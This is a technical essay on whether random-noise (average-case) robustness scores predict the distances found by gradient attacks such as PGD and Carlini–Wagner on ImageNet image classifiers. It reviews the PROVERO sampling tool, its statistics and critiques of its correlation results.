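# Does average-case adversarial robustness predict robustness against specialised attacks in large image classifiers?

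## What average-case and worst-case robustness measure

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of numerical settings learned from labelled pictures. Such a network can do very well on ordinary photographs and still fail on one altered by an amount too small to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made one leading network mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the classifier gets wrong, although it classified the original correctly.

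Adversarial robustness is resistance to small changes to an image that could make a classifier mislabel it. A tester can add random noise to an image many times and count the errors, or run a specialised attack, an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, and record how small a change was enough to cause an error. Testing with random noise is simple and requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so it would be convenient if a good score on this test predicted a good score under attack, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

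Much of the argument concerns four families of network from 2014 to 2016, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. All four slide small filters over the picture through many layers. VGG is a plain stack of 16 or 19 such layers. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry the input of some layers past them, which makes much deeper networks trainable. DenseNet feeds each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in the same block. Inception runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs.

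### Images as points

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the list has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. These values are the coordinates of a point x in d-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with one label, and the surfaces between regions are its decision boundaries. A perturbation δ changes the image from x to x + δ. If a small perturbation moves the image across a boundary into a region with the wrong label, x + δ is an adversarial example.

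Whether a perturbation is "short" depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its size. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|, however many values change. The two norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 150,528 values by one brightness level out of 255 gives an L∞ size of 0.004 and an L2 size of about 1.5, while switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. A distance therefore means little without its norm, and Carlini and Wagner add that no norm matches human perception perfectly. The perturbation bound ε is the largest perturbation size the tester allows, and the points within ε of x form a "ball" around x.

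### Distance, density and hardness

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) defines the minimum adversarial distance, ε_min, as the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. This is the worst-case measure because it is the smallest change to the image that lets an attacker cause an error.

Adversarial density is the fraction of inputs within ε of the image that are adversarial examples. Average-case robustness, which some authors call statistical or probabilistic robustness, is the probability that a randomly perturbed image is still classified correctly. If the noise is uniform over the ε-ball around the image, this probability equals one minus the density. Unlike ε_min, density depends on ε and on the kind of noise.

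Baluta and colleagues converted density into a distance by defining adversarial hardness, ε_Hard, as the largest ε at which the density is still certified to be below a small threshold θ. Their tool, PROVERO, runs the classifier on random points from the ball and applies a statistical test of whether the density is below θ. It repeats the test at other values of ε to find where the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". For their comparison with attacks, they set θ at 0.001, with a tolerance of 0.001 and 99% confidence. Because of the tolerance, a "Yes" rules out a density above 0.002 with 99% confidence, but does not strictly rule out one between 0.001 and 0.002. Computing hardness does not require running an attack.

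Error density and distance to the nearest error (ε_min) can rank classifiers differently. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers and a ball around the same image. The first classifier's nearest error is further away, but it misclassifies most of the ball beyond that distance. The second has an error closer to the image but misclassifies only a small part of the ball. The first is therefore more robust by ε_min, while the second is more robust by density.

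If a classifier labels an image correctly but misclassifies a random sample within ε of it, that sample is an adversarial example. A density above zero at ε therefore always proves that ε_min is at most ε.

The reverse does not hold, because a random sample can contain no errors even when the ball does. A network's scores vary continuously with its input, so a clear-cut error has a small region of errors around it. If the ball includes part of that region, the true density is above zero, but the region may be far too small for random sampling to hit. If a million random samples produce no error, the tester can be 99% confident only that the density is below about five in a million. An adversarial example could still lie very close to the original image, so a sampled density of zero proves nothing about ε_min.

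By the same reasoning, ε_Hard should be at or above ε_min. There are no errors to find below ε_min, so the test should keep returning "Yes" there, barring the small chance that it errs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already made this point about a similar measure, the largest radius at which random noise changes the label with no more than a chosen probability. That radius is an upper bound on the adversarial distance. A certified hardness of 0.05 is a guarantee about how common errors are within 0.05, and does not rule out an error at 0.001.

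### How attacks search

Most specialised attacks are white-box, meaning they need full access to the network, including its internal settings. Attackers use this access to compute the gradient, a list of d slopes that shows how the classifier's output would respond to a small change in each pixel value. Random sampling does not use the gradient and needs only black-box access, in which the tester can only submit images and read the output.

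Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a standard test, works inside a fixed bound ε. It starts from a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss, a number that rises as the classifier moves away from the correct label. It then shifts every pixel value by a small amount α, up or down according to the sign of its slope. If the step leaves the ball, the algorithm projects the point back to the nearest allowed one. In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss:

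x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

The cycle repeats until the loss levels off, and the search can restart from other random points. Each run of PGD shows only whether it can find an error at the chosen ε. To get a distance, Baluta and colleagues ran PGD at 30 values of ε for each image and kept the smallest that produced an error.

The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the shortest perturbation directly. In its L2 form it picks a wrong label as the target and minimises

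‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is positive as long as some other label outscores the target and falls to zero once none does. The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the image over the boundary. If the constant c is too small the attack never gets across, and if c is too large it overshoots and returns an example further away than necessary. So the attack runs a binary search for the smallest c that works, solving the minimisation afresh each time with Adam, a common gradient-based optimiser. A change of variables keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1, and several random starting points reduce the risk of getting stuck.

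The attack-found distance is the smallest successful perturbation that a given attack finds, so it depends on the attack as well as the network. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of their attack's objective function, f, and the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. Mądry and colleagues found more consistent results with PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of small images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The images were handwritten digits and 32 × 32 photographs, which have far fewer dimensions than the 150,528 of a 224 × 224 colour image.

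Researchers now combine attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) describe AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that is used for the most common public ranking of robust models. They also build larger ensembles that keep the shortest perturbation any member finds. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a given ε. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the model to misclassify.

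An attack can also fail against a model that isn't robust. Some models have gradient masking, which makes their gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, is one example. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks later succeeded on every image they tried. Adversarial training is meant to move the errors further from the original images by training the network on adversarial examples generated as it learns.

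### Bounds from above and below

An attack that succeeds at some distance has exhibited an error there, so ε_min cannot be larger. An attack that fails has shown only that this particular search failed. A verifier works from the other side. It tries to prove that no point within a given ε is an adversarial example, and if it succeeds, ε_min must be at least that large. The truth lies between the two:

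largest verified ε ≤ ε_min ≤ attack-found distance.

We would know ε_min exactly if the two ends met, but for ImageNet networks they generally don't, because exact verification takes so much computation. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Within a ball of inputs, some units may be on for one input and off for another. An exact verifier has to consider both cases for each of these units, which can mean 2^s combinations for s units. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives this exponential worst case for any verifier that always reaches a definite answer. VGG16 has about 15 million hidden units and DenseNet121 about 50 million.

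Faster verifiers replace each undecided unit with a loose pair of bounds. They can still prove that a network is robust around an input, but they often reach no verdict. Baluta and colleagues tested ERAN, one of the most scalable tools of the time, on small digit classifiers, and it was inconclusive for more than half the inputs at perturbations above 0.05. On their five ImageNet networks, it always timed out.

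Verification has improved since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists VGG-16 among its benchmarks, with questions that range from perturbing one pixel to perturbing all 150,528 values. Answering selected questions about one ImageNet network is still far from measuring ε_min across a test set. The same competition drew on six much smaller networks trained for provable robustness. With 1,000 seconds allowed per question, a leading verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about these networks, and on 14% of the questions about one of them. Other recent work is also small in scale. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tests its verifier on digits and 32 × 32 photographs, and *FocusBranch* (2026), an exact method for changes to a limited number of pixels, handles networks with up to thousands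 of neurons. In practice, then, comparisons of sampled scores with "the worst case" on ImageNet use distances found by attacks.

### Two kinds of average, two kinds of correlation

"Average-case" is ambiguous because it can refer to two kinds of average. Density averages over perturbations of one image, while a model's published score usually averages over images as well. The average over images doesn't indicate how the perturbations were chosen. For instance, Fawzi and colleagues average a worst-case measure over images when they define a model's adversarial robustness as the mean size of the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label.

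| | Random perturbations | Worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| One image | density at ε, or ε_Hard | ε_min |
| One model | mean density or mean ε_Hard over images | mean ε_min, or robust accuracy at ε |

Carlini and Wagner use "average case" in yet another sense, for an attack whose target label is picked at random.

Average-case and worst-case robustness can be compared within one model or between models. A within-model correlation is calculated over many images given to one network, and shows whether images with high hardness also tend to be far from the adversarial examples that attacks find. A between-model correlation uses one number per network for each measure, and shows whether networks that score as more robust on one measure also do so on the other. A strong within-model correlation doesn't guarantee a strong between-model correlation.

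The usual statistic is Pearson's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely paired values follow a straight line. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only whether the order agrees. For example, if the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 are paired with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, Spearman's coefficient is 1 because the order is identical, but Pearson's is 0.725. Pearson's coefficient can also be raised by a single image that is extreme in the same direction on both measures, even when the other images show no relationship. Baluta and colleagues reported only Pearson's coefficient.

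Multiplying one set of values by a positive constant changes neither coefficient. If hardness were exactly a hundred times the attack-found distance on every image, both coefficients would equal 1, but a tester who read the hardness as a safe distance would be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Converting one distance into the other requires a geometric assumption, such as the half-space model, in which the errors near an image fill everything beyond one flat boundary.

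Baluta and colleagues hold that sampled estimates track attack results closely enough to serve as a proxy when comparing the robustness of two networks. Others argue that adversarial examples can be so rare around an image that sampling misses the ones an attacker finds. A third view is that the two measures serve different purposes, because average-case robustness estimates how often random noise causes an error and worst-case robustness estimates how little an attacker has to change to cause one.

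## The view that sampled estimates track attack results

Baluta and colleagues at the National University of Singapore argue that robustness scores based on attacks are "a moving target". Attacks keep getting better, so an unchanged network that looked robust last year can look fragile this year. Verifiers can't yet determine whether large networks are robust. Sampling needs only black-box access, and the density of errors it estimates doesn't change when someone invents a better attack.

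Work on small networks supports the complaint. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) compared PGD with an exact solver. Within the same bound, the solver found adversarial examples for every image where PGD had succeeded and for some where it had failed. PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest error lay close to the bound, and such misses inflate the attack-found distance only slightly. Larger overestimates also occur. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a new attack brought the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained digit classifier more than 22 percentage points below the figure from PGD.

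An attack can even rank networks' robustness in the wrong order. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) studies networks whose internal values can take only two levels, which makes them simple enough to verify exactly. Training against larger perturbations raised the share of images that the verifier could prove robust at a given small bound, but lowered accuracy under the PGD attack at the same bound. A tester with only the PGD results would have preferred the less robust networks.

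Baluta's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, describes NPAQ, the Singapore group's first tool for measuring density. NPAQ translates a binarised network into a logical formula and estimates how many inputs satisfy it, without sampling. It needs white-box access. It was used on black-and-white digit images of 10 × 10 pixels and networks with at most about 50,000 parameters, and a single formula could take up to 24 hours. Its successor, PROVERO, draws random points instead of using a logical formula, which is why it can handle ImageNet networks.

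### How PROVERO reaches a verdict

For each query, PROVERO has to determine how many random points are enough to tell whether the density within ε of an image is below θ.

The simplest method is to estimate the density closely and compare the estimate with θ. Chernoff bounds, which limit how far an average of independent yes-or-no trials is likely to stray from its true value, give a sufficient number of samples:

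N > 12 · ln(1/δ) / η²

Here η is the tolerance and δ is the highest chance of a wrong answer that the tester will accept. With η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, N is about 55 million. Baluta estimates that one query takes 1,083 GPU hours, assuming a ResNet that processes each image in 71 milliseconds.

Nearly all of that effort is wasted when the density is nowhere near the threshold. If a third of the ball consists of errors, a few dozen samples will make this obvious. PROVERO therefore tries easier questions first. Its basic test takes two densities, θ₁ and a higher θ₂, and tries to tell whether the true density is below the first or above the second. It sets a cut-off between them, draws

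N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

samples, and checks on which side of the cut-off the observed fraction falls. If the true density lies between θ₁ and θ₂, the test guarantees nothing. Because the squared gap is in the denominator, a test with a wide gap is very cheap.

PROVERO alternates between pairs of values below θ and pairs above θ + η. It answers "Yes" if the density is under the lower value of a pair below θ, and "No" if the density is over the higher value of a pair above θ + η. If a round gives no answer, PROVERO halves the gap between the values in each pair. Once the gaps have shrunk to η, it runs a last test, θ against θ + η, and accepts the result. It divides δ among the tests so that their chances of error add up to no more than δ. In one example from Baluta and colleagues, with a threshold of 0.1 and a true density of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples, while the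 simple method needs 55 million.

At the settings for the comparison with attacks (θ = η = 0.001, δ = 0.01), the program can stop early only with a "No". It skips the tests that could give an early "Yes" because the first pair of values below the threshold, 0 and 0.001, are no more than η apart. The first test for a "No" compares 0.002 with 1 and takes 17 samples, the second takes 34, and the tenth takes about 52,000. The last test compares 0.001 with 0.002 and takes about 100,000. A "Yes" always requires all of these tests, which take roughly 177,000 samples in total. Running only the last test, with all of δ allotted to it, would take about 64,000.

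The 17-sample test can also return "No" slightly too often. A single error is enough for a "No", and an image with a density of exactly 0.001 has a 1.7% chance of producing an error in 17 draws, although it is supposed to get a "Yes" at least 99% of the time. Baluta and colleagues use a form of the Chernoff bound that holds only for deviations no larger than the density itself, and here the deviation is about 25 times larger. The certificates stand because a "Yes" rests on a valid bound, but the extra "No" answers would make the measured hardness of an occasional image too low.

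The 99% confidence applies to each query, not to the whole search for ε_Hard. If a search takes ten queries, the probability that all ten answers are right is only guaranteed to be at least 90%, although it will usually be much higher because most queries are not borderline. The search also assumes that the answer switches from "Yes" to "No" only once as the ball grows. That is plausible for a trained network, but the density of errors can fall again if a small pocket of errors near the image is surrounded by correctly labelled points.

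### What it costs

On ImageNet, Baluta and colleagues report an average of about 658,000 samples for VGG16, 645,000 for VGG19 and 664,000 for Inception-v3, which takes a little over half an hour at 0.003 seconds per sample. These figures appear to be totals for four queries on the same image, because the speed test tried four values of ε on each image and a single query cannot use more than 177,000 samples under the published formulas. For θ = η = 0.01, the same formulas give a maximum of 20,753 samples, which exactly matches the number the paper reports for PixelDP, a network with built-in random noise.

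One query on an ImageNet network takes at most nine minutes. If the search for ε_Hard takes ten queries per image, measuring 25 images would take up to a day and a half on one GPU, or less if many queries returned an early "No". That is practical for a research group but slow for comparing dozens of networks. Across both settings of θ and η, the totals rise to between 723,000 and 745,000 samples per image, and the group concludes that PROVERO needs 74 times fewer samples than the simple method. This understates the saving, because it compares several PROVERO queries with one run of the simple method. A single query at the stricter setting needs about 300 times fewer samples.

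The speed test is weaker evidence about the networks themselves. Its perturbations on ImageNet ranged from 2/255 to 14/255 in the L2 norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest is the same size as changing one colour value of one pixel by 14 brightness levels. Random noise that faint should almost never change a label. The sample counts are consistent with this, since they imply that more than four in five queries reached the last test. PROVERO finished within its limit of 2,000 seconds, and fewer than 2% of the ImageNet cases ended without a verdict. That is a real achievement for a tool with a statistical guarantee, but with perturbations this small, the runs could hardly have distinguished robust networks from fragile ones.

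### The correlation experiment

The main evidence for the view comes from a separate experiment on 38 networks. For each network, Baluta and colleagues measured the hardness of 25 images. They then ran two attacks, PGD and C&W, on the same images, using code from the public library CleverHans. For each attack, they computed the Pearson correlation between hardness and the distance the attack found, measuring hardness in the L∞ norm for PGD and the L2 norm for C&W.

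Their averages over all the networks are 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W. (The published C&W coefficients in fact average 0.835.) Few readers would guess from these numbers that 33 of the 38 networks are small classifiers of handwritten digits, trained on the MNIST collection, with between 3,000 and 90,000 hidden units. Among those 33 the averages are 0.88 and 0.86. The five ImageNet networks average 0.72 and 0.65:

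| Network | PGD (L∞) | 95% interval | C&W (L2) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| VGG19 | 0.72 | 0.46 to 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.48 to 0.88 |
| ResNet50 | 0.79 | 0.58 to 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.41 to 0.85 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.72 | 0.45 to 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.11 to 0.74 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.58 | 0.24 to 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.11 to 0.74 |
| Average | 0.72 | | 0.65 | |

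The coefficients are from Baluta and colleagues. The intervals come from applying Fisher's transformation, the usual method, to those coefficients with the sample size of 25. This method assumes that the paired values are roughly normally distributed.

The main strength of these results is their consistency. All 76 coefficients in the full set are positive, across two attacks, two norms and networks whose sizes differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. The MNIST images came from one small pool, so the coefficients are far from independent, but this pattern would still be surprising if hardness and attack distance were unrelated. Images that need a lot of random noise before errors appear tend to be the ones an attacker has to change more.

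The square of Pearson's coefficient gives the share of the variation in one measure explained by a linear relationship with the other. That share is about half for a coefficient of 0.72, but less than a quarter for C&W on DenseNet121 and Inception-v3. On those two networks, an image's hardness would be a poor guide to how far C&W has to move it.

Baluta and colleagues call the correlation surprising and don't offer a mechanism for it. They conclude from it that, when comparing two networks, "we can effectively use adversarial hardness as a proxy" for the distances that attacks find. Elsewhere they make a weaker claim, recommending hardness as a complement to attacks.

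### How much 25 images can show

With 25 images, the intervals are wide. The true coefficient for PGD could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.91 on VGG16 and from 0.24 to 0.79 on Inception-v3. These ranges overlap, and a standard test of the difference between the two coefficients gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the PGD results don't establish that sampling works better on VGG16 than on Inception-v3. Within the Inception-v3 range, hardness could be anything from nearly useless to quite good at predicting the attack result on an image.

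The significance claim has a mistake in it. A p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero if the two quantities were unrelated. Baluta and colleagues state that p is below 0.01 in every case. With 25 pairs, a two-sided test reaches that level only if the coefficient is above about 0.505. Three of the C&W coefficients fall short:

- DenseNet121, at 0.488, has a p-value of about 0.013.
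- Inception-v3, at 0.487, has a p-value of about 0.014.
- A convolutional MNIST network named convSuperRELU_DiffAI, at 0.386, has a p-value of about 0.06.

A one-sided test, which counts only positive coefficients as evidence, lowers the threshold to about 0.46. The two ImageNet networks would then pass, but the third exception would not. The difference between 0.013 and 0.01 matters little. Still, two of the three exceptions are among the five large networks, where the claim matters most.

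Some networks may also have had fewer than 25 images, because the coefficients cover only cases in which the attack succeeded. With fewer images, the intervals would be wider and a correlation would have to be stronger to reach significance. It is hard to tell whether the exclusions raise or lower the coefficients. Where an excluded image has high hardness, the two measures agree, and leaving it out narrows the range of the data, which usually weakens a correlation. Leaving out an image with low hardness removes a disagreement and makes the correlation look stronger. Knowing how many images were excluded for each network would help, but the paper doesn't report this.

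Readers also cannot check the ImageNet coefficients for outliers, which could easily distort results from a sample of 25. Baluta and colleagues plot the image-by-image values for only two cases, both from fully connected MNIST networks. A rank correlation or a scatter plot for each of the five large networks would have addressed this concern with little extra work, since the measurements already existed.

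### Attacks as the yardstick

Baluta and colleagues argue that attacks are unreliable, then use attacks to validate hardness. They state their main result as a strong correlation with ε_min, although they measured the distance found by attacks. If those distances are as unreliable as the group says, a correlation of 0.8 with them does not imply a correlation of 0.8 with ε_min.

The correlation between hardness and ε_min could be higher or lower than the correlation between hardness and PGD. If PGD overestimates ε_min by a random amount on each image, those errors weaken the measured correlation, and hardness would follow ε_min more closely than it follows PGD. But the errors may not be random. An image might have a tiny pocket of misclassified inputs very close to it and a broad region of them further out. Random sampling will almost certainly miss the pocket, and a gradient attack may miss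 it too and find the broad region instead. Hardness and the attack would then agree with each other, but both would be wrong about ε_min. A high correlation between two methods is therefore reassuring only to the extent that they tend to miss different misclassified inputs.

Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that few testers know ε_min for a large network, so the practical choice is between hardness and attacks. A low-compute substitute for today's attacks would then be useful even if those attacks are imperfect. This defence works, but it gives up the original selling point. If we trust a score because it matches the PGD and C&W of 2020, we have no obvious reason to expect it to match a stronger attack from 2026.

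The small networks made it possible to avoid this circularity. Exact solvers like the one Tjeng and colleagues used can find the nearest adversarial example for some MNIST classifiers, so correlating hardness with those exact distances would have tested the claim about ε_min directly. Baluta and colleagues compared only the verdicts of PROVERO and the verifier ERAN. Whenever ERAN proved that a ball contained no errors, PROVERO also returned "Yes", as any working sampler would.

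The group cautions that hardness is "technically different from" ε_min. Their experiment on PixelDP shows that density can be low well beyond the distance at which robustness is guaranteed. PixelDP adds random noise inside the network and averages the outputs, which lets it guarantee that no adversarial example exists within a certain L2 distance of an image. On 25 small colour photographs, PROVERO certified a density below 0.01, with a tolerance of another 0.01, at five times the guaranteed distance. The result does not show whether there were any errors within that larger distance, and the group reports no attack on this network that might have found one.

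### The step to comparing networks

Even if the correlations are real and about as large as they look, they are correlations within individual models. The advice to use hardness as a proxy concerns comparisons between different networks, which the experiment doesn't test. A later chapter of Baluta's thesis gives a reason for caution. In it, she studies attacks that try to discover which records a network was trained on. She finds that networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy are generally easier to attack, but the relationship reverses when she groups the networks by architecture.

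The thesis came out in December 2023, about two and a half years after Baluta and colleagues presented PROVERO at the 2021 International Conference on Software Engineering. It reprints the 76 coefficients and the claim that every p-value is below 0.01, and it adds no images or attacks. No independent rerun of the experiment seems to have appeared, although the project's web page, *Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Nets*, points readers to the code. Later work has had other aims. The main method in *ProbVerNet*, a toolkit that includes a method from 2025, uses sampling to tighten a verifier's bounds on a network's outputs, not to predict what an attack will find.

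The thesis adds a page on future work, where Baluta discusses the number of samples. She writes that other researchers had reduced it since PROVERO appeared, but that sampling has a natural limit when the events being counted are rare.

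## The view that sampling misses what an attacker finds

The sceptics start from Baluta's point about rare events. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that, in simple mathematical models of a classifier, errors can be almost impossible to hit at random but still easy for an attacker to reach. They then looked for the same pattern in trained networks.

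### Why noise misses a nearby boundary

Their simplest result concerns one image and one flat decision boundary at distance ε_min. A tester draws points uniformly from an L2 ball of larger radius r around the image. The probability that a point lands on the wrong side of the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε_min²/r²)^(d/2),

where d is the number of values in the image. For a 224 × 224 colour image the exponent is 75,264, which makes the bound minute unless the noise is enormous:

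- At twice the adversarial distance, it is below 10^−9,400.
- At ten times the distance, it is about 10^−329.
- At a hundred times the distance, it is about 0.03%.

Random noise is spread over all 150,528 directions, and only the part that points toward the decision boundary moves the image closer to it, whereas an attack points entirely in that direction.

Sutton and colleagues move from one image to images in general by modelling two classes of data, each inside a ball of radius 1. The centres are a short distance, 2m, apart, so the balls overlap almost completely, and a flat boundary runs midway between the centres. This classifier would perform badly in two or three dimensions, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so nearly every point is about m from the boundary, on the correct side. The model's only condition on the data is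 that the points are nowhere more than A times as dense as they would be if they filled the ball evenly.

Under these assumptions, a random point very probably gets the right label, has an adversarial example only slightly further away than m, and keeps its label under much larger random noise. The gradient points exactly along the shortest route across the boundary, so even a simple attack finds that route. For m = 0.05, A = 1 and the dimension of an ImageNet picture, the formulas imply that at least 99.97% of points have an adversarial example within 0.06, while random noise of size up to 2.5 produces a wrong label with probability at most two in ten million.

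A variant of the model isolates the effect of the margin, the gap between the data and the boundary. Each class fills half a ball, with the flat sides of the two halves facing each other. If these sides touch, typical points lie so close to the boundary that noise pushes a steady share of them across, however high the dimension. With any fixed gap between the sides, that share shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. In high dimensions, even a small margin is therefore enough to make random tests miss the weakness.

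It is doubtful how far the two-ball model applies to photographs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) raises this problem for related results, which use the geometry of high-dimensional space to argue that adversarial examples are inevitable. Those arguments fail if the images of each class occupy small, well-separated regions, and checking whether natural images do so is generally intractable. The two-ball model faces the same objection, because confining the data to small regions makes A very large. In the example above, suppose that 23 of the 150,528 coordinates, measured from the ball's centre, had to be positive. A would rise to at least 8 million, and the upper bound on the probability of a noise error would exceed 1, so it would no longer constrain that probability. Real photographs must be far more confined than that, because their neighbouring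 pixels are nearly equal.

This objection does not apply to the result for a single image, because that result assumes nothing about the data, though it does assume a flat boundary. Sutton and colleagues extend their theorems to boundaries that rise and fall around a plane, but for noise ten times the adversarial distance, the extended bound is informative only if the slope of the boundary stays below roughly one in ten.

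### Two thousand random perturbations per image

Sutton and colleagues ran experiments on three collections of small images, CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. For each pair of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, they trained a separate small VGG-style network to tell the two apart. For ImageNet, they used pretrained ResNet50 and VGG19 networks and 20,480 photographs.

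The attack was basic. It computed the gradient once, tried 256 evenly spaced distances in that direction, and kept the shortest that changed the label. Among correctly classified ImageNet images, it succeeded on 94.2% for ResNet50 and 97.1% for VGG19. The group then scaled 2,000 random perturbations to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the L2 size of the successful attack on each image. An image counted as failing if any of the 2,000 changed its label.

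| Attackable test images that failed | Values per image | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.06% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 1.4% |

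The figures for the three small collections are medians over pairs of classes. Even an image that failed kept its label in most draws. In one example, noise ten times the size of the attack changed the label of a cat image in 83 of 2,000 draws and of an aeroplane image in 4.

The ImageNet rows are strong evidence of a gap between noise and attacks. If 2,000 draws produce no error, the tester can be 99% confident that the adversarial density is below 0.23%, which is close to the level that PROVERO certifies. The hardness (ε_Hard) of nearly all these photographs would therefore be around ten times the distance at which the attack found an error, or more. A stronger attack would widen the gap, since it would find errors closer to the image.

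Results on the small images also show that the flat-boundary formula is unreliable when the attack-found distance is used for ε_min. On CIFAR-10 at ten times the attack size, the formula predicts that at most one image in 5,000 will fail, but about 41% did. The most likely explanation is that the one-step attack overestimates ε_min. If the attack-found distance were 1.6 times ε_min on a CIFAR-10 image, 2,000 draws at ten times the attack size would have an even chance of finding an error. On ImageNet, it would have to be about 11 times ε_min to give the same chance, which may be why so few photographs failed.

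One pair of traffic signs, "keep right" and the end of a no-passing zone for lorries, provides direct evidence that the attack sometimes overshot the nearest error. On 1.8% of the attackable test images, random noise no larger than the attack's perturbation caused an error, so the attack had missed a closer one. Curved decision boundaries could also produce extra errors under noise, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

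### Noise that leans towards the attack

A supporter of sampling could reasonably ask for more than two thousand draws. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, drew up to 700,000 per image for a ResNet-50, with perturbations bounded in the L∞ norm, and again counted an image as failing if a single draw was mislabelled. This test is more likely to find failures than PROVERO, which draws fewer points per query and tolerates a small share of errors. The noise search still made far fewer images fail than gradient attacks did at the same ε, and it came close to them only when ε was large.

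Rossolini then measured what happens between pure noise and a pure attack, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. Two were ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The others were WideResNet-101, a ResNet with more filters in each layer, and ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch draw on information from all the others. For each image the procedure is:

1. Run an attack and take the direction v of its perturbation, scaled to an L2 length of 1.
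2. Draw Gaussian noise z, with an independent random value for every coordinate, and shift it towards the attack by adding κ·v.
3. Rescale the sum to the size of the attack's perturbation, add it to the image and record the label.

The directional perturbation risk is the share of wrong labels over 256 draws. At κ = 0 the noise has no preferred direction, and as κ grows the perturbation approaches the attack. Rossolini's reference point is κ = d^(1/4), which is just under 20 for these images.

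On ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, PGD with 20 steps succeeds on all the images. Noise shifted towards the direction PGD finds, at the reference κ, causes errors only 1.5% of the time, and between 0.9% and 1.9% of the time on the other three networks. κ has to reach 244 before a quarter of the noise draws cause errors on ResNet-50.

Stronger attacks scored lower on this measure. PGD with only 5 steps scored 2.6%, while the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, scored 9.4%, although it succeeded on fewer images (92.9%). Rossolini also designed an attack to find broad regions of error by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image at each step. It succeeded on 99.0% of images, but almost 90% of the shifted noise around its directions was still harmless.

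The 1.5% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because at the reference κ the noise "shifted towards the attack" is still almost at right angles to it, and so is unlikely to have much of the attack's effect. The random part has an L2 length of about 388 and the shift only about 20, which puts the perturbation roughly 87 degrees away from the attack. Even at κ = 244 the angle is about 58 degrees.

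The L∞ norm exaggerates the contrast further. Rescaling Gaussian noise to an L∞ size of 4/255 sets the largest of 150,528 values to 4/255 and leaves a typical value at about a fifth of that. PGD pushes most values much closer to the limit, so its perturbation is several times longer in L2. If the 700,000-draw search generated its noise in the same way, part of that gap has the same cause. In the L2 experiments, the noise and the attack have equal length, and a wide gap remains. At an L2 bound of 1, PGD with 20 steps succeeds on 99.9% of images for ResNet-50, while the shifted noise causes errors 5.3% of the time.

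These percentages are also averages over images, and the typical image may be more stable than the average. When Rossolini plotted the risk for each image under the noise-averaging attack, the images with a high risk at low κ were mostly ones the network had classified with little confidence, so a minority of low-confidence images probably accounts for most of the errors.
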